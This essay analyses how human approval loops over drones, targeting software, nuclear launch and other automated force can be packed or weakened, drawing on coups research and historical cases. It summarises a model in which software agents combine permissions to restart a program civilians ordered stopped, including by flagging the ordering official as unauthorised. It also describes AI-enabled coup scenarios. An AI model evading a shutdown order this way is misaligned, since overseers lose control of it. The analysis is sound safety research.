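# Who Staffs the Approval Loop over Automated Force

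## What is an approval loop over automated force, and who sits in it today?

Automated force means drones, robots, weapons or policing systems that can find targets or apply force with little human labour. An approval loop is the people who must consent before anyone uses such a system, and the procedure by which they give or withhold consent. Armies, police departments and legislatures have adopted many rules that put a human somewhere in this procedure. Most of the rules describe an act, such as exercising judgment, confirming a match or authorising a strike, without specifying who must perform it.

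The same approval rule can have opposite effects depending on who fills the post. It spreads a veto across the approvers if they owe their jobs to different people, but if one ruler picks them all and can dismiss them all, the veto belongs to the ruler, who has little reason to use it. Political scientists and lawyers have long studied this problem in armies, ruling parties, nuclear forces and courts, mostly without considering machines.

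### In the loop and on the loop

An approver is a person in the approval loop whose refusal can stop or delay a use of force. Military writers distinguish a human *in* the loop, who must consent before the system acts, from a human *on* the loop, who watches the system act by itself and may interrupt it.

This difference matters for staffing because it determines what happens when no one acts, although people usually discuss it in terms of reaction time. A vacant post blocks the strike if a human must consent first, but the strike goes ahead if a human may only interrupt it. A ruler who needs consent therefore has to find people who will say yes, while one who faces only possible interruption can appoint people who will keep quiet or leave the post vacant.

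Where the automation starts is also in dispute. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on the subject, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can pick out and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, since the choice of target increasingly happens there. A person who signs a target list compiled by software is consenting to automated force, even if an ordinary piloted aircraft drops the bomb.

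In the war in Ukraine, according to the same paper, a typical strike by one small first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Only the commander is formally an approver. But the pilot can also keep the drone on the ground by declining to fly, and the engineer can do so by declining to fit the charge. They have this veto because the strike needs their labour, even without a rule granting it. CSIS treats the number of people required as a burden that software should reduce.

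### What rulers lose when they stop needing soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy. Anyone who wants to seize power must therefore persuade many soldiers to help. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI systems that can fully replace soldiers remove the need for persuasion. If those systems take orders from one person, ordinary people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders no longer acts as a check.

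Once force is automated, the only human consent still needed is whatever a rule requires. In an army of a hundred thousand, every soldier could refuse an order, even though nobody planned for most of those refusals, while an automated force with three approvers has only three people who could refuse.

The argument applies even if only part of an army is made up of robots. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters could keep the other units from intervening. The argument also applies if the people who design the robots have no bad intent. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a government under threat from a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first, so nobody finds out which they will obey until the two conflict.

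The three researchers recommend training the machines to refuse unlawful orders, but they doubt that this will be enough. Commanders may not trust a machine with that judgment, and a leader with good AI advice could draft legal justifications that the machine accepts. They therefore also recommend that no single individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need the approval of several high-ranking officials, with possible judicial vetoes.

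These two designs respond differently to a refusal. If each junior officer commands a small group of weapons, a refusal takes away only that officer's share, much as a mutinous company does today. A ruler can go ahead with the rest if it is strong enough. If a large group of weapons needs several approvals before it moves at all, one refusal can halt the whole group. This rule, called joint approval, requires every approver to consent, and its strength depends on how likely each one is to refuse. Forethought suggests that larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and that a court could strike down unlawful orders. More tentatively, it suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. That would leave any human insurrection at home to the human army, so a ruler would still depend on soldiers in the situation where he would least like to.

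One fair objection is that soldiers have often fired when ordered, so the check that automation removes was never reliable. But the argument depends only on rulers worrying about refusal often enough to be cautious. Another is that a leader strong enough to plan a coup may also be strong enough to abolish the approval rule first. The researchers concede this, but reply that some protections can't be removed without other people's agreement and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came along. A harder problem is that approvers can't help if the machines secretly obey someone else or a hacker takes them over.

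The proposal calls for "several" "high-ranking" officials, but it also leaves open who appoints them and whether the head of state can dismiss them on the morning of the order.

The report's case depends on AI far more capable than what existed when it appeared in April 2025. CSIS judged in 2026 that no military had yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone, with Russia's V2U the closest. But funding is growing quickly. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 sought roughly $54 billion for it. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By early December, the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for firming it up in an internal memo (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon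 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The posts in a targeting cell

A targeting cell is the staff that turns intelligence into a list of things to strike. Four posts matter most here.

The intelligence analyst finds and checks possible targets. The legal adviser tells the commander whether a strike would be lawful. The commander decides, or delegates the decision within set limits, and answers for the result. The operator controls or supervises the weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, gives the example of an operator aboard an American destroyer in the Red Sea. A loitering munition, which can circle before it attacks, uses AI to identify and track a suspect vessel, and the operator must exercise judgment before authorising the attack.

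Formally, only the commander and whoever holds delegated authority can give consent. In American practice, the lawyer advises and the commander may overrule the advice. But all four people can obstruct approval. An analyst who thinks a building is a school can leave it off the target list, and a lawyer can put an objection in writing that the commander will later have to explain.

Of the four, software replaces the analyst's work first. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. The Pentagon's main remedy is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that displays possible targets on a digital map and moves them through a workflow for military leaders to consider.

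The best-known figure on how targeting software affects staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had refined the Maven software through a series of exercises. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed comparably to the US cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

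This hundredfold reduction means that far fewer people now need to see a target list before a strike. Each person no longer needed could once have queried an entry, slowed it down or told someone outside. But most of the 2,000 gathered, sorted and passed on information rather than approving targets, so the comparison does not show that 1,980 vetoes disappeared. It is also limited because the small cell proved itself largely in exercises and the large one in an invasion.

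The public record is thinner for the 2026 campaign against Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Maven, joined to Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale. By March 2026 every American combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the software for replacing work across "eight or nine systems", in which humans were "literally moving detections left and right", ABC 17 News reported. His figure was for systems, and no headcount for the Iran cells comparable to Probasco's appears to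 be public, so outsiders cannot say how many people were in a position to refuse a strike.

The people who remain in the loop have more to answer for. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander who must answer for AI recommendations that he or she "neither built nor reviewed", with ninety seconds to decide. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Lack of time to refuse is a separate problem from fear of refusing.

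### What three rules require of the approver

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It contains two approval loops, which commentators often treat as one.

One requirement in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs the use of a weapon. Systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have defended the vagueness of "appropriate" for years. In Geneva in March 2026, the Lieber Institute recounts, they rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, arguing that the right amount of human input varies with the system and the mission. The directive calls for trained personnel but doesn't specify how many people must approve the use of force or what rank they must hold.

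The other loop governs whether an autonomous weapon may be developed or fielded. DoD ManTech, an official Pentagon site, describes it as a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment, required unless the weapon meets specific exemptions. Under the 2023 text, three officials must all approve: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research (before development) or for acquisition (before fielding). The exemptions cover, among other things, supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

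This is real joint approval by named offices whose holders are confirmed by the Senate. But the three officials approve a type of weapon once, and no particular strike needs their consent after that. The president nominates all three and can dismiss the under secretaries at will. Outsiders cannot easily learn whether the reviewers ever refuse. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

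The directive is also easy to change because it is not a statute, so the executive can rewrite the list of approvers that is supposed to restrain the executive itself. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum does not name anyone to approve the use of force. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system the military depends on, a point at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. Both provisions favour control by the president.

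A change in targeting doctrine may matter more from day to day. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without publishing it. Under the existing rules, a human operator initiates each action. Under the new version, AI would launch some steps under human supervision, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop for those steps. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military officials still decide on each engagement. Both accounts can be true, since the steps that AI launches may all come before the decision to fire, though they also determine what reaches the person making that decision.

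Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is rare in setting a minimum number of human reviewers. When a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition on a street camera, produces a match, nobody may act on it until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

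The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the settings in which a match is most likely to end in force. The Act does not cover military systems. Under its recitals, both people may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's own operator, so a police force could satisfy the rule with two colleagues who report to the same sergeant. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest.

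On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill. The police proposed to fit the robots with explosive charges for cases where lives were in imminent danger and other means had failed. Only the chief of police, an assistant chief or the deputy chief for special operations could authorise lethal use. After a week of protest, the board reversed itself and barred lethal use for the time being.

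Having three approvers is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because any one of them could authorize a use of force alone. Under this arrangement, known as alternative approval, a use of force is blocked only if every approver refuses. All three also sat in one chain of command, under a chief whom the mayor appoints.

| Rule | Number | Rank | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, review of a weapon type (2023 text) | Three, jointly | Named senior offices | Nothing beyond the office | Senate confirmation; no protection from dismissal |
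| Directive 3000.09, use of a weapon | No minimum | "Commanders and operators" | Training | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two, jointly | "Authority", no set rank | Competence and training | Separate checks, but one employer may supply both people |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Any one of three | Top command | Nothing beyond the office | None |

Critics of these rules also tend to overlook career pressure on the approver. Human Rights Watch argues that real human judgment depends on training, information, time and procedures. An approver could have all of these and still approve a strike because the person who wants it also decides the approver's promotion.

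### Five variables

Several properties of an approval loop determine how much its veto is worth. *Number* is how many approvers there are and how many must agree. *Selection* is which person or body, called the appointing authority, chooses them and from what pool. *Vetting* is the checks a candidate must pass, which may test competence, reliability or just obedience. *Tenure* is how long an approver keeps the post and who can end it early.

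*Independence* is the degree to which an approver's choice does not depend on the ruler or on the other approvers. A statute can require at least two approvers and six-year terms, but it cannot make approvers independent just by saying they must be. Approvers become independent, if at all, through how they are chosen, checked and protected, and a ruler who wants a compliant loop can attack any of those steps. The usual method is packing, which means filling the loop with people chosen because they will consent.

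## How many approvers does a veto need?

How often a group of approvers blocks an unlawful request depends on how their answers are combined, not just on how many approvers there are. The Pentagon's review of new autonomous weapons requires all three named officials to consent, while San Francisco's short-lived rule for armed robots required only one of three. Suppose each official has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful request and decides independently. The Pentagon's rule would then stop 49% of unlawful requests, and San Francisco's would stop 0.8%.

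### From one refusal to a veto

Suppose each of n approvers independently refuses an unlawful order with probability p. Under joint approval, the order goes through only if all of them consent, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a block is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under alternative approval, the order is blocked only if all of them refuse, which has probability pⁿ.

With p = 0.2 and five approvers, joint approval, where all must consent, stops 67% of unlawful orders. Alternative approval, where one consent is enough, stops 0.03%, or about one in three thousand. Adding approvers widens the gap. With twenty, joint approval stops 99% of unlawful orders and alternative approval stops practically none.

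A threshold rule requires k out of n approvers to consent, so blocking an order takes n − k + 1 refusals. Under majority vote, a committee of five blocks an order only if at least three members refuse. With p = 0.2, that happens only 6% of the time, while a single approver would stop 20% of unlawful orders. Whenever each member is more likely to consent than to refuse, the refusers usually lose a majority vote, and they lose more often as the committee grows. With twenty-one approvers at p = 0.2, a majority vote stops about one unlawful order in a thousand.

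The 20% is an assumption, and the true figure would vary with how afraid approvers are, how much time they have and what they know. The calculation also assumes that approvers decide independently. Those who share a boss or a briefing tend to consent or refuse together, which moves the result under every rule closer to the 20% for a single approver.

### When the requester picks the approvers

A rule that requires three signatures but lets the commander collect them from anyone on a list is a threshold rule. It blocks an order only if so many people refuse that fewer than three are left to sign. Suppose each official independently refuses an unlawful order with probability p = 0.2. Requiring the signatures of three named officials would stop 49% of unlawful orders, while requiring any three from a list of five would stop 6%. With a list of twenty, at least eighteen people would have to refuse,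 which would happen less than once in a billion orders.

Adding approvers therefore weakens the veto, even though more people take part. The commander may not have to try several of them, because after a few months he will know who signs. The veto keeps its original strength only if someone other than the requester assigns the approvers and one refusal binds the rest, so that the requester can't take a refused request to the next office.

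### How many loyalists a ruler needs

A loyalist never refuses, so p is zero for a loyalist. To be certain of consent, a ruler needs one loyalist under alternative approval, a majority under majority vote, k under a threshold rule, and all n under joint approval.

Few rulers need certainty, however. If four of five joint approvers are loyalists and the fifth refuses 20% of the time, the ruler gets approval 80% of the time. Joint approval protects well only if the last independent member is likely to refuse. But that member can still block an order, whereas under a threshold rule k loyalists can approve it even if everyone else refuses.

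A ruler who is one of the approvers needs one fewer loyalist. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* relays a 1992 report in Time magazine that control of Russia's nuclear weapons required two of three parties: the president, the defence minister and the defence ministry. Under this rule, the president needs only one other party, which could be a loyal minister if he appoints the minister himself.

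### What joint approval costs

Approvers also block lawful requests because they misread the evidence, take too long or can't be reached. If each approver independently blocks 2% of lawful requests, a panel of five who must all agree blocks about 10% of them, and a panel of twenty blocks 33%. Commanders who lose a third of their lawful requests will press for exemptions with good reason.

The table uses the same assumptions throughout: each approver independently refuses 20% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones.

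| Who must consent | Unlawful orders stopped | Lawful requests stopped | Loyalists needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single approver | 20% | 2% | 1 |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | Practically none | 1 |
| Three of five | 6% | 0.008% | 3 |
| Four of five | 26% | 0.4% | 4 |
| All five | 67% | 10% | 5 |
| Eighteen of twenty | 79% | 0.7% | 18 |
| All twenty | 99% | 33% | 20 |

Tolerating one or two refusals prevents most of the wrongful stops that a unanimity rule causes. Requiring four of five approvers works better than relying on a single approver, both for stopping unlawful requests and for allowing lawful ones. Requiring eighteen of twenty keeps most of the protection of unanimity while wrongly stopping fewer than one lawful request in a hundred. However, one or two objectors can no longer stop a request, which matters if a ruler has already packed the other eighteen seats.

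All of this depends on approvers refusing unlawful orders more often than lawful ones (20% versus 2%). Adding approvers can amplify their ability to distinguish the two, but if they can't tell them apart at all, they will refuse both equally often and no rule for combining their decisions can help.

### Two keys and one president

American land-based nuclear missiles have a two-person rule. When a launch order arrives, two officers in an underground launch centre check that it is authentic, take two keys from a locked safe and turn them at the same time. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. Their key turn counts as one vote, and a launch requires a second from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

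Knight-Boyle (2025) reports in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and that two crews' votes are enough to launch. Casting a crew's vote requires joint approval by its two officers, but a launch could go ahead even if all six officers in the other three crews refused. If each officer independently refused 20% of the time, a crew would cast its vote 64% of the time, and the ten officers together would stop the launch only 6% of the time. If a launch required joint approval by all ten, they would stop it 89% of the time.

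The Air Force does not want a single crew to be able to veto a launch. According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the service's public affairs staff, requiring two votes keeps one crew from "going rogue" and lets other crews override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The Air Force also screens out people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. If every crew in the complex were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio, so even ten refusals might not prevent a launch.

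The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's concurrence, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Its *Defense Primer*, updated in January 2026, still describes the nuclear command system as supporting the president's exercise of that authority. To give an order, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. A command centre turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and the crews check its codes against their own sealed card.

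The crews can use this procedure to confirm that the order is genuine, but not to learn why the president gave it or whether an attack is under way. As Knight-Boyle points out, they therefore have no basis for judging whether it is lawful. Military law requires them to disobey unlawful orders, but they also work under a presumption that an order from competent authority is legal.

The people who could judge an order sit higher up, at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he found it implausible that these officers would simply carry out an illegal order. If no attack were under way, they would have time to ask questions and call in advisers. But the Congressional Research Service says doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

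Senior officials have twice tried to add themselves to the loop. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers would have had no duty to obey either man, and that both men might have been unable to stop a presidential order even if they had heard of it.

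Many people can prevent a missile launch that the president hasn't ordered, but only the president formally approves the order itself. Some bills in Congress would add other approvers. The launch crews' job of checking a code and acting on it is the easiest part of the procedure to automate, and automating it would remove the chance that someone hesitates to turn the key.

### Making a machine count to k

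A computer can also check that several people have consented. The engineer builds a weapon that stays locked without a secret number, then splits that number among the approvers so that at least k of them must combine their shares to recover it.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

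Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, used a curve instead of locks. In the simplest case, any two approvers suffice and the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line might start at height 7 and rise by 3 with each step to the right, reaching 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Each approver gets one of these points. Any two points fix the line, which can be traced back to 7. One point does not reveal the secret, because a line through it could start at any height.

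If three people must agree, the line becomes a parabola, and in general a k-of-n rule uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so every possible secret remains equally likely to anyone holding k − 1 shares, however much computing power they have.

Shamir's scheme enforces a bad approval rule as reliably as a good one. Shamir shows how to give a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that any three executives can sign a cheque, or the president alone. A weapon controlled this way would nominally have a k-of-n rule, but one person could authorize its use. Shamir also lists as an advantage that new shares can be added without changing the old ones, as long as k stays fixed. In an approval loop, this would let whoever issues the shares pack the group of approvers, turning three-of-five into three-of-twenty,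 possibly without the original five ever noticing.

Weapons designers took up these schemes early. Gustavus Simmons, who worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a missile battery with twelve officers in his 1989 conference paper *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. Each officer holds a share, but even all twelve together can't launch until a superior commander sends one more piece of information. After that, any two can launch, and the commander can later revoke that power. This lets the battery fire even if an enemy destroys headquarters. Simmons also covers actions governed by treaties, in which each country's team must enter its own part and no party can stand in for another. This second design is more useful against packing, because if a court and a legislature each hold a part that nobody else can supply, a ruler can't reach the required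 number of approvers by adding generals.

In plain secret sharing, someone creates the secret and knows it before splitting it, and some device reassembles it each time it is used. Threshold signatures, which cryptographers developed from the late 1980s, can remove both weaknesses. The approvers can generate their shares jointly, so nobody ever holds the whole key. To approve an order, each signs it with their share, and any k partial signatures combine into one valid signature, which the weapon checks against a stored public key. Neither method protects against a person who can rewrite the weapon's software, because that person can delete the check.

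### The internet's root key

A k-of-n rule has operated publicly since 2010 in the Domain Name System, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers computers use. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a translation is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends in a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages that key through its affiliate PTI, which carries out the technical work known as IANA.

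IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year to use the root zone's key-signing key (KSK). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating the key takes three of seven "crypto officers". Seven other people hold shares of the key that unlocks the backups, and recovery requires five of them. The procedure works. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the system switched to a new root key on schedule on 11 October 2026, although ICANN received reports that some systems were affected.

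A three-of-seven rule protects well against loss and theft. The ceremony can proceed with four officers absent, and a thief with two officers' credentials cannot meet the threshold. But the rule provides a weak veto, because blocking approval takes five refusals. If each officer refuses independently with probability p = 0.2, that happens about 0.5% of the time.

IANA chooses the officers itself. Anyone interested sends in a statement, and when a post falls vacant, staff compare the statements with published criteria, which include integrity, knowledge of the system and geographical spread. Candidates then go through a background check. Officers serve without pay, and nobody from an organisation affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* makes officers eligible for compulsory retirement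 after five years, but at most one may be retired this way at each regular ceremony. IANA may also dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen current officers from thirteen countries, seven for each of two sites. One has served since 2010. But the organisation that needs the signatures also picks the officers who unlock the key. The ban on affiliates reduces this weakness without removing it.

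The operator also owns the building. According to slides hosted by RIPE NCC (2020), the European address registry, each officer takes home a metal key to a deposit box, but the box, with the officer's smart card inside, stays in the operator's safe. The card's PIN adds no protection, because the published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card.

The pandemic tested how much the officers' consent mattered. In March 2020, as travel shut down, IANA proposed a ceremony attended only by staff. Staff would obtain three officers' credentials either by having the officers send in their keys or by drilling open the boxes. IANA's head, Kim Davies, explained that the facilities had been designed to allow staff-only ceremonies for disaster recovery. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a technical mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence".

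ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the officers gave their keys to different staff members and followed the April ceremony by video, while seven people did the work on site. Because the officers cooperated, nobody had to drill. ICANN also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that it would not need another ceremony that year. ICANN had sound reasons and streamed the proceedings publicly. But the plan showed that staff could open the safe without the officers' help, and the extra signatures left the officers no opportunity to refuse for the rest of 2020.

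A US government option from 2008, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the root key into fragments held by separate organisations, so ICANN's staff could not have got at it by drilling open safe deposit boxes.

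## When do several signatures amount to one?

If five officials all give whatever answer one person wants, their five signatures are worth no more than that person's own.

Ties among the approvers can do similar damage. Five retired judges who are old friends might all misread the same case, even if none of them fears the ruler.

### What approvers depend on

Five questions about each approver uncover most of these ties. Who appointed them? Who decides their promotion, pay and next job? Who can dismiss them, prosecute them or send soldiers to their home? Where do they get their facts about the request? And do they share a school, regiment, party or ethnic group with the ruler or the other approvers?

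The same person can be independent in one way and dependent in another. A judge with life tenure still depends on the ruler if the ruler's staff write the only briefing. Appointing better people wouldn't solve that, because honest approvers who read the same false report will all consent. Group identity is the hardest tie to judge from outside, because old classmates may trust each other too much to check, fear losing friends if they refuse, or barely know each other.

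### One patron, five seats

Suppose a joint approval loop has five approvers, and each independently refuses an unlawful order 20% of the time. The loop then blocks 67% of unlawful orders. If there is a 50% chance that one patron has filled all five seats with people who never refuse, the overall chance of a block falls to 34%, because a loop filled that way blocks nothing.

Adding seats does not fix this if the patron fills the new ones too. With twenty approvers, the chance of a block rises only to 49%. If q is the chance that the patron has packed every seat, the chance of a block is (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). More seats push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged, so the chance of a block can never exceed 1 − q.

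Dividing the appointments among several patrons helps. In the table, each patron independently has a 50% chance of choosing only people who never refuse. When two patrons share five seats, one fills three and the other fills two.

| Joint approvers | No packing | A different patron for each seat | Two patrons | One patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 69% | 49% |
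| 100 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 75% | 50% |

With five seats, most of the damage comes from having more loyalists and only a little from their sharing a patron, but with twenty seats, most of it comes from the shared patron.

If the ruler's faction is small, q may fall as the loop grows, because twenty loyalists are harder to find than five. But a ruler with a mass party or a large officer corps has plenty of candidates, since an approver who only has to say yes needs little skill. The two patrons must also be independent of each other, because if the ruler controls both, the one-patron column applies.

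### Independence in a model of software agents

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a paper about computing infrastructure, offers a useful way to look for shared causes. It models five software agents that help run a military cloud and examines whether their ordinary permissions can combine to restart a dangerous program that civilian leaders have ordered to stop. Sahoo and Shenk worked everything out by hand, without code or an experiment, and they make no claims about officials or politics.

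They define independence as "administrative and causal, not a label". A backup control outside the agents' system is not independent if both rely on the same service to verify identities, because whoever controls that service can lock out the backup. The same goes for shared power, staff, suppliers or network routes. Among human approvers, the equivalent might be a judge whose security pass the president's office can cancel.

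No agent in the model can undo the stop alone from the starting state, but agents can undo it together in two ways. In one, a scheduler marks the program as critical and makes a spare copy that the stop order doesn't cover, and a continuity controller starts the copy. In the other, a planning agent marks the program as critical, a cyber-defence agent flags the civilian who gave the order as unauthorised, which voids the stop, and the controller restarts the program. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, ten can defeat the order.

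Sahoo and Shenk then define the interdiction number as the smallest number of elements whose removal would block every such violation. Here it is one, because both routes depend on the controller, so the defender needs only one well-placed safeguard.

We can measure an approval loop by the smallest number of people a ruler must control to prevent every effective refusal. If one personnel chief can replace all the approvers before the order goes out, that number is one, whether there are five approvers or twenty.

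The model also has four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. None is dangerous alone, but two of the six possible pairs are, and so is every set of three. Each office could therefore approve its own power in good faith without anyone approving the combination. One remedy is to bar an agent from making a request that relies on a condition it created. For officials, this would mean that whoever declares an emergency can't also approve the use of force under it.

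### The NKVD troikas, 1937–38

The troikas of Stalin's Great Terror nominally joined three institutions. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, set up the first one in Western Siberia on 28 June 1937. The provincial head of the NKVD, the secret police, chaired it, and the other members were the public prosecutor and the first party secretary, according to *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's biography of the NKVD chief Nikolai Yezhov. Gregory recounts in *Lenin's Brain* that a few days later Stalin sent a secret telegram giving 65 regions five days to list enemies "to be shot" and staff their own troikas.

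Yezhov's Order 00447, dated 30 July, gave each region two quotas, a first category of people to be shot and a second to be sent to the camps. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, which draws on the historian Nicolas Werth, puts the national totals at 75,950 and 193,000, to be completed in four months. The operation lasted until November 1938. By then the troikas had sentenced 767,000 people under this order alone, and executioners had shot 387,000 of them, about five times the original first-category quota.

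This pace left little time to judge each case. Gregory calculates that even the original targets implied 883 executions and 2,240 prison sentences every working day. The Omsk troika once issued 937 death sentences in one day. Even if it had sat for the full 24 hours and heard no other cases, it would have had about a minute and a half for each.

Each troika consisted of the local NKVD chief, who chaired it, a prosecutor and a party secretary. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) introduces the troikas as panels of NKVD officers, which is wrong about their membership but describes fairly well how they operated. NKVD teams investigated the cases by a "simplified" procedure and passed the results to the troika, so the prosecutor and the party secretary judged the NKVD's work from its own files. All three members answered to superiors in Moscow who had already decided roughly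 how many people to kill.

Any of the three signatories could in principle have refused. Regional chiefs needed permission to exceed their figures, so a region could also have refused more quietly by staying below them, or at least by stopping when it reached them. Many leaders did the opposite. The Omsk chairman asked for a higher limit on 1 August, before the operation had formally begun. In February 1938, according to a telegram in the Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016), officials in Gorky told Stalin that the region's troika had sentenced its full 9,600 people. The regional party committee then requested another 3,000 executions and 2,000 camp sentences.

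We can't tell from these requests whether the officials were eager or afraid. The purge had already reached party officials when Stalin ordered the troikas, so a secretary who refused to sign risked appearing on someone else's list. One regional police chief warned his subordinates that they would face a military tribunal if they even mentioned the figures. Asking for more victims may have looked like the safest way to prove loyalty. Either way, the party's signature added nothing to the NKVD's, because the same people in Moscow could reward or destroy both signatories.

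### South Korea's martial law decree

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. According to the Constitutional Court's later verdict, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the law required the cabinet to deliberate first, the prime minister and relevant ministers to countersign the proclamation, and the president to notify the assembly without delay.

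Yoon had close ties to several people in key security posts. Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun, Interior Minister Lee Sang-min and Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, had all attended his high school. South Koreans quickly blamed a school clique, but the evidence for that is mixed. Yoon and Kim met at school, while some of the others attended years apart from Yoon and probably did not know him then (The Korea Times, 2025). Lee later testified that he had objected to the decree, according to The Asia Business Daily's *On the Day of Martial Law, Cabinet Members Expressed Concerns*.

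Yoon's power over appointments probably mattered more than the school. Yoon Min-sik (2025), in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*, reports a special counsel's conclusion that the president had been preparing since at least October 2023. His talks with Kim and the generals laid the groundwork for choosing who would run the martial law command. On this account, he was picking people more than a year before he asked any minister for an opinion.

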